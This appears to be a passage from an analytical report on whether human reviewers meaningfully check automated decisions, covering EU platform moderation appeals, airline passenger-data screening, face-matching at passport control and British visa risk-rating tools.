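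A reversal rate also isn't an error rate for all moderation, since users with a good case are more likely to complain. Even so, TikTok's figures are hard to reconcile. TikTok says 97.6 per cent of its automated removals later proved accurate. If the other 2.4 per cent applied to all 259 million actions it took on its own initiative, it would have made about 6.2 million mistakes in six months. Yet it reversed about 7 million decisions after complaints, and some users with a good case must have decided not to complain. Some of these complaints may have concerned decisions by people, or reports that TikTok had rejected, which would narrow the gap. TikTok may also apply a more generous standard to complaints than it uses to assess its automated removals.

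The rule has considerable merit as a procedural safeguard. No platform could have a person carefully examine every post, so it makes sense to save human attention for disputed decisions. Users can also supply context that the first decision lacked. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed since the DSA took effect. That is about 50 million corrections, though some platforms offered appeals before the law required them.

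The objection is that a platform can satisfy the rule without any real human judgement. A 46 per cent reversal rate shows that the complaint process does not simply approve the first decision, but a second, better program could produce the same rate, with an employee clicking to accept each of its answers. The complaint stage would then be quasi-automated too, and the published figures would be the same.

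Outside checks give some reason to take this objection seriously. The DSA requires yearly independent audits, and the accounting firm KPMG found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, with complaint handling among the worst. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's October 2025 preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions did not comply with the DSA. Neither finding shows that reviewers decide complaints without real scrutiny, because a complaint process can also fail by being hard to find or understand.

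Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body, whose reviewers do not work for the platform. The rule on internal complaints does not require this independence. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which covers online marketplaces as well as social media, reports that these bodies went against the platform in 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025. Users took only about one dispute to these bodies for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided, and they probably chose their strongest cases, so the rate among all rejected complaints could be far lower. A dispute body could estimate that rate by reviewing a random sample of rejected complaints without seeing the platform's verdict.

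## Airline passenger data in the European Union

EU countries use software to search airline bookings for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and an analyst must review every passenger it flags before the police receive the case. Analysts rejected about 81 per cent of these flags in 2019, a rate calculated from figures in the European Commission's review of the screening, *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020). Platforms do not have to report the equivalent rate for their own reviewers. Wagner used passenger searches as an example of quasi-automation, and the analysts' rejection rate is a useful test of that claim.

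### Two checks on every booking

A passenger name record (PNR) is the information an airline holds about a booking, such as the itinerary, contact details, travel agent, means of payment, seat and baggage. Passengers supply it themselves, and airlines do not have to make sure it is complete or correct. Some records contain only a name and basic flight details.

An EU directive adopted in 2016 requires airlines to send passenger records for every flight into or out of the EU to a Passenger Information Unit, a national office that screens them. The records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure. Countries may also collect records for flights within the EU, and by 2020 all but one of the participating countries had notified the Commission that they would.

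The unit's software runs two checks. The first compares passengers with police databases, such as national watch lists and the Schengen Information System (SIS), which European police and border guards use to share alerts about people and objects they are looking for. The second compares each booking with preset risk criteria, also called targeting rules, and can pick out someone with no police record. A rule might flag passengers who paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a route that drug traffickers often use. Other warning signs include luggage that does not fit the length of the stay, or a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would normally choose.

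The Commission gives examples of arrests that followed each kind of check. After a database match, police at the airport arrested a fugitive with a six-year sentence for drug offences. In another case, police found four kilograms of heroin on a passenger whose booking fitted criteria based on earlier smugglers. The European Data Protection Board (2021), which brings together national data protection authorities, objected that the ordinary passport check would have found the alert on the fugitive anyway, because the fugitive was arriving from outside the EU, and that the booking data only gave the police more time to prepare. This objection does not apply to the heroin smuggler, who was previously unknown to the police.

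### From a hit to the airport

A positive result from either check is a "hit". If an analyst in the passenger unit confirms the hit, it becomes a "match" and goes to the police, customs or another authority.

| Stage | Who decides | How a case can end there |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | Software, using databases and criteria that people have chosen | There is no hit, so nobody opens the record |
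| Individual review | An analyst in the passenger unit | The analyst discards the hit |
| Response | Police, customs or another authority | Officers take no action, or check the passenger and let them go |
| Oversight | A data protection officer, the national data protection authority or a court | They find that the screening was unlawful, usually after the event |

In Belgium, the unit has 24 hours to validate a hit, according to *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* by Forget (2025), a Brussels lawyer. The service that receives the hit must then follow it up within an appropriate time, for instance by arresting the passenger at the airport or checking their identity. The unit's staff are seconded from the police, customs and the civilian and military intelligence services, so they are likely to be better qualified than a newly trained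 content moderator, though they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who wrote the alerts.

Analysts often have too little information. Without a date of birth, they may be unable to tell whether a passenger is the person in the database or someone with the same name. An SIS alert may also give too little detail about the offence for them to tell whether the directive covers it. The directive covers only terrorism and listed serious crimes, so an analyst may have to discard a hit on the right person because the offence is too minor.

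The data protection officer checks whether the screening is lawful but is not responsible for approving each hit. The officer can examine everything the unit processes and, in many countries, helps review the risk criteria. At the time of the Commission's review, the laws of four countries did not expressly allow the officer to refer unlawful processing to the national authority.

### Four in five hits discarded

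The Commission reports that in 2019 the software flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers whose data the units had collected, and that the units passed on 0.11 per cent. For every million passengers:

- 1,000,000 × 0.0059 = 5,900 flagged
- 1,000,000 × 0.0011 = 1,100 passed on
- (5,900 − 1,100) ÷ 5,900 = 81 per cent discarded

In 2018, 2,500 passengers per million (0.25 per cent) were flagged. Analysts passed on 400 per million (0.04 per cent) and discarded the other 84 per cent of hits.

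In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union cited the same review and said that at least five in six matches in 2018 and 2019 had proved incorrect. Five in six is 83.3 per cent, which fits 2018 but is slightly too high for 2019. Rounding in the published percentages cannot explain the difference, because the unrounded figure for 2019 could be at most 82.4 per cent. The judges, or the adviser whose opinion they followed, most likely rounded 4.9 in six up to five.

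A bigger problem with the judges' statement is the word "incorrect". The Commission's figures count the hits that analysts did not pass on, and a discarded hit was not necessarily wrong. It may have named the right person for an offence outside the directive, or the analyst may have been unable to confirm it. One country told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because confirming them without more data would be too cumbersome and ultimately impossible. Some of those passengers could have been the people the police wanted.

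The discard rate also depends on how each country sets up its software. Some units do not search the SIS at all, some search only the alerts most relevant to serious crime, and others search all alerts and leave analysts to remove hits that fall outside the directive. A unit in the last group will discard more hits than the others even if its analysts are no more sceptical. The Commission acknowledges that the national statistics are not fully standardised, so the fall from 84 to 81 per cent does not show that analysts became more willing to trust the software.

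Small percentages still affect many people. The European Data Protection Board applied the 2019 rates to 924 million air passengers and estimated that about 5.45 million would be flagged in a year, of whom analysts would pass on about 1.02 million. The estimate is rough because the passenger total is from 2018 and may include flights that the units did not screen.

Spread evenly over a year and the 27 countries that the directive then covered, the estimated 5.45 million hits would be about 550 per country per day. At 19 seconds each, the pace of the moderators in India, one analyst could review them in just under three hours. Units in large countries would have far more hits, and the Commission describes the reviews as time- and resource-intensive, but this volume would not require analysts to decide in seconds, as some moderation quotas do.

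### Why rare offenders produce so many false positives

Most hits could be false positives even if the software were very accurate, because serious offenders are a tiny share of air passengers. Suppose that 100 in a million passengers are offenders. The software flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of everyone else:

- 100 × 0.99 = 99 offenders flagged
- 999,900 × 0.005 = about 5,000 innocent passengers flagged
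- 99 ÷ 5,099 = 1.9 per cent precision

The software is right about 199 out of every 200 innocent passengers, yet 98 per cent of its hits are wrong. In general, if b is the share of passengers who are offenders, s the share of offenders the software flags and f the share of innocent passengers it flags, then

precision = bs ÷ [bs + (1 − b)f]

Raising s to 100 per cent would add only one correct hit. Lowering f would make much more difference, but the software would have to flag only about one innocent passenger in 10,000 for half its hits to be correct.

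Innocent passengers can still outnumber offenders after human review. If analysts cut the 5,099 hits to 1,100, the number passed on per million passengers in 2019, and kept every offender, 1,001 of those passed on would still be innocent. The real proportion could be much higher or lower, because nobody knows how many offenders fly and because a confirmed match with an arrest warrant is more reliable than a suspicious booking, but it would be a mistake to read the 2019 figure as a count of offenders.

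The database check has a similar difficulty with common names. Suppose a wanted man flies once in a year and 200 other passengers share his name. A search by name produces 201 hits, of which one is correct. Adding the date of birth would remove nearly all the false hits before an analyst saw them. Airlines normally have dates of birth only when the law requires them to collect passport data. At the time of the Commission's review, EU law required this only for flights arriving from outside the EU, so national authorities wanted to extend the requirement to flights within the EU.

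Better data would lower the discard rate without any change in how analysts work. It might also worsen automation bias, as Lyell and Coiera's review of consistently accurate systems suggests. The many bad hits waste analysts' time, but they also give analysts a constant reason not to trust the software.

### Wagner's claim about officers

Wagner argued that police officers would in practice carry out every search the software suggested, whatever their formal powers. In this account, the software estimates the probability that a passenger belongs to a particular group of criminals, sometimes using social media data bought from private companies. Officers choose how high the probability must be before they check someone, and some can later adjust the software if it performs badly, but Wagner thought they had no real choice about individual passengers. Wagner based this on conversations and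 the 12-second average for passport desks.

The discard rate contradicts this claim for the passenger units. Their analysts reject four hits in five, which is the regular disagreement that Wagner's own criterion of agency requires. They also start work before the flight leaves, so the time available at a passport desk hardly affects their decisions. The high discard rate is notable because passing a hit on looks safer for the analyst. An analyst could be in serious trouble for discarding the record of someone who then commits an attack, whereas the airport police can clear an innocent passenger whose record is passed on.

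The rate does not cover the officers at the airport, who receive only matches that an analyst has already confirmed. Wagner may be right about these officers. Belgian law requires them to follow up, and the Commission notes that authorities usually have a duty to act when they come across a possible offence. The officers also know that both the software and a colleague have flagged the passenger as suspicious, and Howard and colleagues found that an earlier decision from either source can sway people.

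An officer can act on every match without rubber-stamping. If a court has ordered a passenger's arrest and the passport confirms who they are, the officer has no good reason to ignore the match. A match based on risk criteria leaves the officer more to decide, such as whether to question the passenger, search their bags or do nothing. A fair test of Wagner's claim would be to count how often officers do nothing after a match based on risk criteria.

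The police often do not tell even the passenger units what happened. The Commission found that feedback was limited in some countries, where authorities cited confidentiality, data protection and unfinished investigations. Authorities in one country believed that reporting back on individual cases would be unlawful processing of personal data. This weakens Wagner's explanation that officers follow the software partly because police forces use searches to calibrate it, since a search cannot improve a unit's targeting rules if the unit never learns the result.

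### How well do analysts choose?

Analysts who discard 81 per cent of hits are clearly not approving whatever the software produces, but they could still be choosing badly. Suppose that 300 of the 5,900 hits per million passengers deserve police attention. Analysts who discarded 4,800 hits at random would pass on only about 56 of those 300, but they would have the same discard rate as analysts who passed on all 300.

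The published totals combine two checks that require different kinds of judgment. After a database hit, the analyst has to establish whether the passenger and the person in the database are the same, which a date of birth can settle in seconds. When a booking triggers a targeting rule, the analyst has to judge whether the passenger's behaviour is suspicious. No similar fact can show that the software was wrong, because the passenger really did pay cash or take the unusual route. An analyst who correctly discards thousands of mistaken names might still accept most of the hits from targeting rules, and the overall discard rate would barely show it. Automation bias is most likely to matter with targeting rules, so the Commission should publish a separate discard rate for each check.

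*Epistemic fusion* (Glouftsios and Leese, 2023), a study of passenger units, is the best account of analysts' work. It describes how analysts validate and discard data, combine hits with traditional investigative knowledge, and adjust the result so that officers can act on it. An analyst who does this exercises real judgement. But the fact that units work this way does not mean they do so for every hit, and a hit with an obviously wrong name needs no such effort.

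None of these figures shows how many offenders the software missed, because nobody opens the record of a passenger who produces no hit. Units could get some idea by checking, when police arrest a trafficker who arrived by air, whether the software had flagged the booking and, if so, whether an analyst had discarded the hit. This would separate the software's misses from the analysts', though it would not cover offenders who were never caught.

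### What the Court of Justice required

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's passenger data law in 2017, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU Court of Justice. Forget recalls that the judge in charge of the case was particularly concerned at the hearing about the number of false positives. The EU court nevertheless upheld the directive in June 2022, provided that governments interpret it narrowly.

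The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that false positives limited the system's suitability, but said that its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human review that follows. The review is therefore central to the legal case for screening every passenger. If analysts approved hits without checking them, the Court's main answer to the error rate would no longer hold.

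The Court held that each unit must give analysts clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the result is discriminatory. An analyst must not pass on a hit that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion. Units must keep records of the human review as well as the automated checks, and governments must give them enough staff and equipment. If the analyst and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the analyst's conclusion.

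These rules address several of Wagner's criteria, including support, information and authority, but they set no minimum time for a review. They also cannot ensure that analysts agree on what counts as reasonable suspicion. If a hypothetical passenger bought a one-way ticket in cash the day before flying, one analyst might suspect a courier, while another might see a person visiting a sick parent. The Court says that the risk criteria must include exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. Hypothetically, a return booking or a family travelling together might count in the passenger's favour. Written criteria would help because an auditor could compare what two analysts did with similar bookings.

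The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the risk criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that people might be unable to understand why such a program had produced a hit, which would make the analyst's review pointless and leave the passenger unable to challenge the hit. It is less clear whether a unit could use a model that engineers had trained once and then left unchanged. Such a model would not change by itself, but it could be just as hard to understand. According to Forget, some scholars think the Court might accept AI if the algorithm is transparent and people take part.

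Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities do not have to disclose the criteria themselves at that stage. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the reasons and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless state security is at stake. The same applies to the criteria that analysts use in their reviews.

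This right is of little use to people who do not know that a hit led to their search. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads the judgment as apparently requiring the authorities to notify people after a positive match. On a narrower reading, the authorities must give an explanation only to passengers who face a decision such as a search, and passengers whose hits an analyst discards would never learn of them.

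Critics thought the Court trusted the reviewers too much. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) argues that it overlooked automation bias and gave too little guidance on how to make human review effective and consistent. The discard rate partly addresses the first criticism, though not for hits from targeting rules. The second is harder to answer because the Court told each country to write its own rules. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the digital rights network EDRi, objects to the screening itself because it treats everyone as a suspect until databases and algorithms clear them. More careful human review would not resolve that objection, since the software would still search every passenger's booking.

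### How Belgium applied the judgment

The judgment also limited how many passengers countries may screen and how long they may keep the data. According to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022), a country may cover all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports. It also may not keep every passenger's data for five years as a general rule.

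In October 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court annulled parts of the national law and prohibited the passenger unit from using self-learning systems that people do not control. But it decided that Belgium's threat level, then two on a scale of four, was enough to justify screening all flights within the EU and other forms of transport. It also considered the country's small size, central position and many international institutions.

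Parliament amended the law in May 2024. The police can no longer use the data for border control, and an investigating judge must authorise searches of stored records. Screening still covers flights within the EU, with an independent reassessment of the threat every three years. The law keeps the five-year retention period for as long as the threat lasts. Forget, who writes from the Ligue's side of the case, considers this a very flexible reading of the judgment. Forget reported in January 2025 that the group was preparing to challenge the new law.

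Belgium's decision to keep screening flights between EU member countries also affects the analysts. These make up about three-quarters of flights in the EU, and their records are the most likely to lack passengers' dates of birth. A narrower system would have spared analysts many hits they cannot confirm. The reforms Forget describes mostly concern which records the unit may collect and who may search them, and much less how an analyst should judge a hit.

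Outsiders also have little information with which to judge the software. In the Netherlands, the passenger unit uses a system called the Travel Information Portal to collect, store and analyse records. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* reports that, as of 2023, the public had no detailed account of the portal's role in generating risk criteria or of how it compared passengers with them. A Dutch passenger who wanted to contest a hit would first have had to ask the government how the system worked.

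## Passport checks and face-matching software

Analysts who screen airline bookings can spend hours on a flagged booking, but an officer at passport control has to decide with the traveller at the desk and a queue behind. The officer must judge whether the traveller is the person in the passport, now often after software has compared the faces. In experiments, people match unfamiliar faces badly, shift their decisions towards the software's result, and usually end up less accurate than the software alone. Officers most clearly use their own judgement when they question visitors about their plans.

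### The 12-second figure

Border guards supposedly have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is "legitimate or not". Wagner took this often-quoted figure from *Twelve Seconds to Decide*, a 2014 book by Fergusson about Frontex, but does not say who timed the guards, at which borders, or whether timing started before the guard opened the passport. The average could also combine travellers whom guards wave through with visitors whom they question for several minutes. It is safest to read the figure as a rough description of border work more than a decade ago.

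Other figures are longer, but they include the time spent scanning documents and taking photographs. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites targets of 40 to 70 seconds for processing each passenger, and the European Commission gives an average of 70 seconds for registration in the EU's new border database. A guard could still spend only 12 seconds of a 70-second check on the decision.

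Twelve seconds is enough to compare two faces. Participants in several earlier studies took 5 or 6 seconds when nobody hurried them. But the officer also has to read the screen, examine the passport and perhaps ask a question.

### What the officer sees at the desk

*An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK*, by Britain's border inspector (Tuckett, 2026), describes the system that British border officers use. It verifies the passport's chip and shows watchlist results, fingerprint matches and details of any visa or electronic travel authorisation, the permission many visitors now need before travelling. The officer compares the traveller's face with the photograph and can ask about the visit, a practice Border Force calls "intentions testing".

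An officer who doubts a traveller's identity, documents or story must refer the traveller for further examination. The decision at the desk is therefore mostly triage, and making it in a few seconds may be reasonable if the officer is free to refer people.

Some of the information on the screen is out of date. Staff repeatedly told Tuckett's inspectors that old immigration records caused unnecessary stops, although Border Force had issued instructions in October 2025 for removing them.

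### Automated gates

At an automated gate, the traveller scans a passport and a camera takes a picture. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* explains the comparison. Software turns each face into a list of numbers, or vector, and usually scores their similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

The software treats a score above a set threshold as a match. Raising the threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine travellers, whose passport photographs may be years old.

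An officer watches the results on a screen and can overrule them. Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* lists the exceptions staff must handle, including failed face matches, database hits, faulty chips, children, and people who slip through behind someone else. According to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, one officer typically monitors up to seven gates. If each traveller took a hypothetical 20 seconds, seven gates would admit someone about every three seconds. An officer could not properly compare every face at that rate, so when the software accepts a traveller, it is in effect making the decision.

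Border officers check the travellers whom the gates reject, but nearly all of those travellers are genuine. Frontex once estimated that gates would wrongly accept 0.1 per cent of impostors and wrongly reject 5 to 10 per cent of genuine travellers. At those rates, if ten of every 100,000 travellers were impostors, the gates would reject about 5,000 to 10,000 genuine travellers and probably all ten impostors. The figure of ten is hypothetical because the true scale of the problem is unknown, according to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*.

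- Genuine travellers rejected: 99,990 × 0.05 to 0.10 = about 5,000 to 10,000
- Impostors rejected: 10 × 0.999 = 9.99

The officer would meet 500 to 1,000 genuine travellers for every impostor, and so would have good reason to assume that any given rejection by the gate was a mistake. Gates in airports performed worse than estimated, rejecting many genuine travellers and accepting some men as women.

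Those error rates are now old. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes a 2024 experiment in which a research program correctly sorted all 160 pairs of faces, though identical twins are still hard to tell apart and airport cameras may produce worse pictures. Better software would also make a gate's rejection a more useful warning to the officer. If gates rejected only 0.5 per cent of genuine travellers, the officer would meet about 50 of them for each impostor.

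### How well passport staff match faces

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office, who issue passports rather than check them at a border. Thirty officers compared students standing at their desks with photographs shown on a screen for ten seconds. They wrongly rejected 6 per cent of valid photographs and accepted 14 per cent of fraudulent ones. The photographs were only days old, and the researchers had to choose each false one from a small, varied group of students, whereas a real impostor can look for a passport whose owner is a closer match.

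In a later test with photographs alone, 27 officers took much longer than 38 students but were no more accurate overall. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79.2 per cent, against 81.3 per cent for the general public. Neither years of service nor the office's training predicted who did well.

If officers accepted 14 per cent of the impostors whom the gates had rejected, they would let in 1.4 of the ten by overruling the gates, compared with the 0.01 whom the gates had accepted. A rejection might make officers more suspicious than the staff in Sydney were, but hundreds of false alarms could just as easily make them less suspicious.

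Searching a database is even harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used a program that compared an applicant's photograph with more than a million passport pictures and returned eight candidates. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant among them or say that the person was absent.

| Group | Number of people | Correct |
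|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who use such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff checked an average of 60 lists a day at work, yet did no better than people who had never seen such a list. The task is hard partly because the software fills each list with the closest lookalikes from a huge database. In an earlier benchmark, the program put the right face in its top eight about 90 per cent of the time, but that helps little if the reviewer then picks the wrong person.

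### How a machine's answer changes the judgement

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports three experiments in which students judged pairs of faces already labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". Each experiment had 30 participants and 210 pairs, 15 of which showed different people. In the first two experiments, a fifth of the labels were wrong. In the third, participants saw no wrong labels until the last 70 pairs, and they learned from early feedback to trust the labels.

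| What participants did | Accuracy lost to a wrong label, same person | Accuracy lost to a wrong label, different people |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to ignore the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Checked whether the labels were right | 18 points | 22 points |
| Checked them after learning to trust them | 25 points | 39 points |

The losses are relative to pairs with correct labels. When participants were checking, they spotted 70 per cent of mismatched pairs correctly labelled "different", 69 per cent of those labelled "unresolved", and only 48 per cent of those wrongly labelled "same". Compared with an unresolved label, a correct one therefore barely helped, while a wrong one made participants miss many more mismatches. A gate that accepts an impostor likewise gives its supervisor a wrong "same" result.

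The 39-point loss deserves some caution because it is based on only 30 judgements, as each participant in the third experiment saw just one wrongly labelled pair of different people. But its direction matches the results of Howard and colleagues. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found a stronger effect when masks made the faces harder to compare (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*).

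### Does it help to judge first?

One remedy is to hide the software's answer until the officer has decided. Hua, Hancock and Carragher used this order in a 2025 experiment, reported in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. The 129 participants saw each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they matched. They then saw the answer of a simulated program, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their own.

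| Viewing time | Correct before seeing the program's answer | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 63% | 78% |
| 5 seconds | 66% | 79% |
| 10 seconds | 68% | 80% |

When people had five times as long to look, their unaided accuracy rose by only about five percentage points, so the 12-second limit is probably not the main reason for errors in matching faces. The program's advice improved accuracy much more. But participants would have done better still by copying the program every time, because they rejected its correct answers more often than they caught its mistakes.

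Even after making their own judgement first, participants switched to the program's answer in 138 of the 774 cases where it was wrong. They switched in 72 of 218 cases when they had been guessing, and in 15 of 225 when they had been definite. An officer who is unsure about a face is therefore the most likely to defer to the software, which may well also be less accurate on those faces.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since the faces disappeared before the program's answer came up, whereas an officer can look at the traveller again. The experiment also had no group that saw the answer first, so it cannot show how much judging first protects people. The greater benefit of judging first may be that it creates a record of the officer's independent judgement. Earlier research found that statistically combining independent human and machine judgements could produce better results than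 either alone, but this requires the officer to judge before seeing the machine's answer. The record would also show how often officers changed their minds.

### When impostors are rare

People miss more impostors when impostors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In Papesh and Goldinger's experiment, participants missed nearly twice the share of mismatched faces when mismatches made up a tenth of all pairs instead of half. Other researchers have found the same effect among professionals.

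Part of the explanation is that accepting nearly everyone is a sensible way to avoid mistakes. If the officers in Sydney had checked the 100,000 travellers at ordinary desks, with the same error rates, they would have caught 8.6 of the ten impostors and wrongly challenged about 6,000 genuine travellers. An officer who admitted everybody without looking would make only ten mistakes. No busy airport could cope with 6,000 false challenges. Officers must therefore challenge far fewer travellers than the staff in the test did, and they will miss more impostors.

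Officers also rarely find out when they have let an impostor through. If one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, an officer who checks 500 travellers a shift meets one about every 20 shifts, and nothing happens at the desk to reveal a mistake. This lack of feedback helps to explain why experience did not improve performance in Sydney, where White and colleagues note that staff seldom received feedback on their decisions. The laboratory figures probably understate the problem, because even a mismatch rate of one in ten is far higher than an officer is likely to see.

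Showing a similarity score instead of only a verdict can reduce this bias. Only 16 of the 160 pairs in the 2024 experiment showed different people. One group of 54 participants saw the program's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups became equally good at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match", and so missed more impostors.

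*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* concludes that officers should see the program's score. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that seeing the verdict alone caused the bias towards answering "match". Another 111 people, who had no software, showed about as much bias as those who saw only the verdict. The rarity of mismatches probably caused the bias, and the scores partly corrected it by showing people when the program was close to its threshold. Nobody in either assisted group got every answer right, although the program did and participants knew that it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests.

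### Training and selection

The training at the Sydney office taught staff to compare faces part by part, but it made no measurable difference. Telling trainees whether each answer was right looks more promising, though the gains so far are modest. *Face matching in a long task* reports that neither enforced rest nor moving between desks maintained accuracy.

Choosing the right people may work better. Some of the Sydney officers scored 100 per cent on a test while others scored below 70, and earlier research suggests that such differences are stable. The facial examiners also did much better than their colleagues at checking candidate lists, but there were only seven of them, and nobody knows whether their skill came from training, feedback or natural ability. An airport could hardly put an examiner at every desk, but it could send them the travellers whom the gates reject, because a good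 human decision matters most in those cases.

A border agency could find its best matchers with a test that takes less than an hour. It could also insert known cases into the daily work, as White and colleagues suggest, to measure staff performance and make the target less rare.

### What the Entry/Exit System changes

The EU's Entry/Exit System records non-EU visitors staying up to 90 days. It became mandatory on 10 April 2026, according to Holiday Expert's *Europe's New EES Border System* (2026). At their first crossing, visitors give fingerprints and a facial scan, which the system stores with their passport details and the date and place of entry or refusal.

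The Commission's average of 70 seconds for this is disputed. Eunews (2026) reported that Airports Council International, which represents airport operators, says checks can take up to five minutes. Both figures could be right, since an average can hide many slow cases and the first registration takes longest. Frontex expected the queues to last up to two more years, according to Biometric Update's *Frontex warns EES border queues could persist for another two years*.

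The system should make it harder to use a lookalike's passport. If the real owner has already registered, an impostor's fingerprints will not match, even if the faces look alike. But if the impostor registers first, the database will link the impostor's face and fingerprints to the owner's name, and later checks will confirm the false identity. A careful passport check therefore matters most at the first crossing, which was also when queues were longest in 2026.

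Some airports responded by not taking fingerprints at peak times. Permission to skip them was due to end in September, but eight EU countries and Switzerland asked to keep it, according to a news report carried by Youboox. Skipping fingerprints shortens the queue by removing a check that does not depend on an officer's ability to match faces.

### Queues and the pressure to admit

Britain is outside the Entry/Exit System, but its officers face the same conflict between speed and scrutiny. Non-British nationals made 59 million arrivals in 2025, and Border Force refused entry to 18,279 people who then left, about one for every 3,200 arrivals. Where it recorded a reason, 53 per cent of refusals were made because the officer did not believe the person was a genuine visitor, and 9 per cent because the person had no acceptable passport or identity document. Information on a screen can help an officer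 judge a visitor's plans, but the officer still has to make the judgement, so refusals of the first kind are some of the best evidence against rubber-stamping at the border. However, the totals include stowaways and people who chose to turn back, whose cases involved little or no discretion.

Officers told Tuckett's inspectors that managers had pressed them to admit passengers whom the officers wanted to examine further. Long queues had to be reported to senior management, while refusals attracted less attention. The inspectors concluded that some people had escaped further examination that officers thought necessary. As in the Polish job centres, this was a failure of authority more than of attention, because the officers had formed a judgement but could not act on it.

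Refusing someone also takes more work than admitting them. The officer has to build a case, record it in a system that staff find awkward, and get a manager's approval. Inspectors examined 100 refusals and found none that was obviously wrong, though they had not set out to check whether each decision was correct. Twenty-five of the files lacked a clearly argued reason. A sample of refusals cannot reveal travellers who were wrongly admitted, including any whom an officer admitted reluctantly.

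Staff have few ways to improve. In the inspectors' survey of 520 people, 56 per cent said that their initial course had not prepared them for refusals, and 68 per cent had received no feedback on that work in six months. Respondents may have been unusually dissatisfied, but only two of the 100 files contained a note showing that a manager had reviewed the case afterwards.

Britain plans a "contactless" border, with more checks before travel and fewer conversations on arrival. Many officers suspect that the real aim is to cut staff. The Home Office told the inspectors that it was still studying the effect of asking fewer questions. In an earlier analysis, it had concluded that electronic travel authorisations would do little to detect known threats and might make unknown ones harder to identify. Even a perfect gate would admit a visitor who lies about the purpose of a trip if that person has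 a valid passport, a clean record and a matching face.

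## British visa risk ratings and immigration enforcement recommendations

Visa officers usually decide from a file, before the applicant travels. From 2015 to 2020, the British Home Office used software called the "streaming tool" to rate the risk of visa applications as green, amber or red before officers opened them. In the best figures available, officers often departed from its red ratings but rarely from its green ones. Another Home Office program, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends migrants for enforcement action such as removal from the country. Caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation, but not for accepting one.

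### How the streaming tool rated applications

Britain processed about 2.9 million visa applications in the year to March 2016, more than three-quarters of them for visits. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), by the border inspector of the time, describes how the tool sorted them. After staff had entered an application, the tool worked through a series of yes/no questions, known as a decision tree, and gave it one of three ratings:

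- Green meant low risk, often because the applicant had kept to the rules on earlier trips.
- Amber meant that the evidence was limited or evenly balanced.
- Red meant that the applicant's circumstances made refusal more likely.

Istanbul also used a "super green" rating for cases that required "limited or no judgement", a phrase that comes close to an official description of quasi-automation. The Home Office considered these cases suitable for more junior staff.

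Amber and red applications got extra checks, which the Home Office calls "enrichment". Officers might verify documents, phone an employer or interview the applicant's British sponsor. Small changes could affect the ratings. Croydon staff recalled that when someone temporarily deleted one question, some applications that would normally have been green were rated amber, which created extra work.

The Home Office fed the tool data on known immigration abuses and updated it using intelligence and feedback from officers. Istanbul updated it more often than Croydon did, and staff in Istanbul seemed to trust the tool less as a result. Frequent changes may have reminded them that the ratings could be wrong.

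### Benchmarks in minutes

Each rating had its own daily benchmark for visit visas. The times below assume seven working hours (420 minutes) after breaks.

| Rating | Croydon, decisions a day | Minutes each | Istanbul, decisions a day | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super green | Not used | – | 100 | 4.2 |
| Green | 75 | 5.6 | 70 | 6.0 |
| Amber | 35 | 12.0 | 35 | 12.0 |
| Red | 25 | 16.8 | 30 | 14.0 |

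Even 4.2 minutes is about 13 times what the moderators in India had for each item. But a visa officer may have to read bank statements and employment letters, compare them with the application form and record the reasons for the decision. In Croydon, officers also did their own photocopying, which the benchmarks did not allow for.

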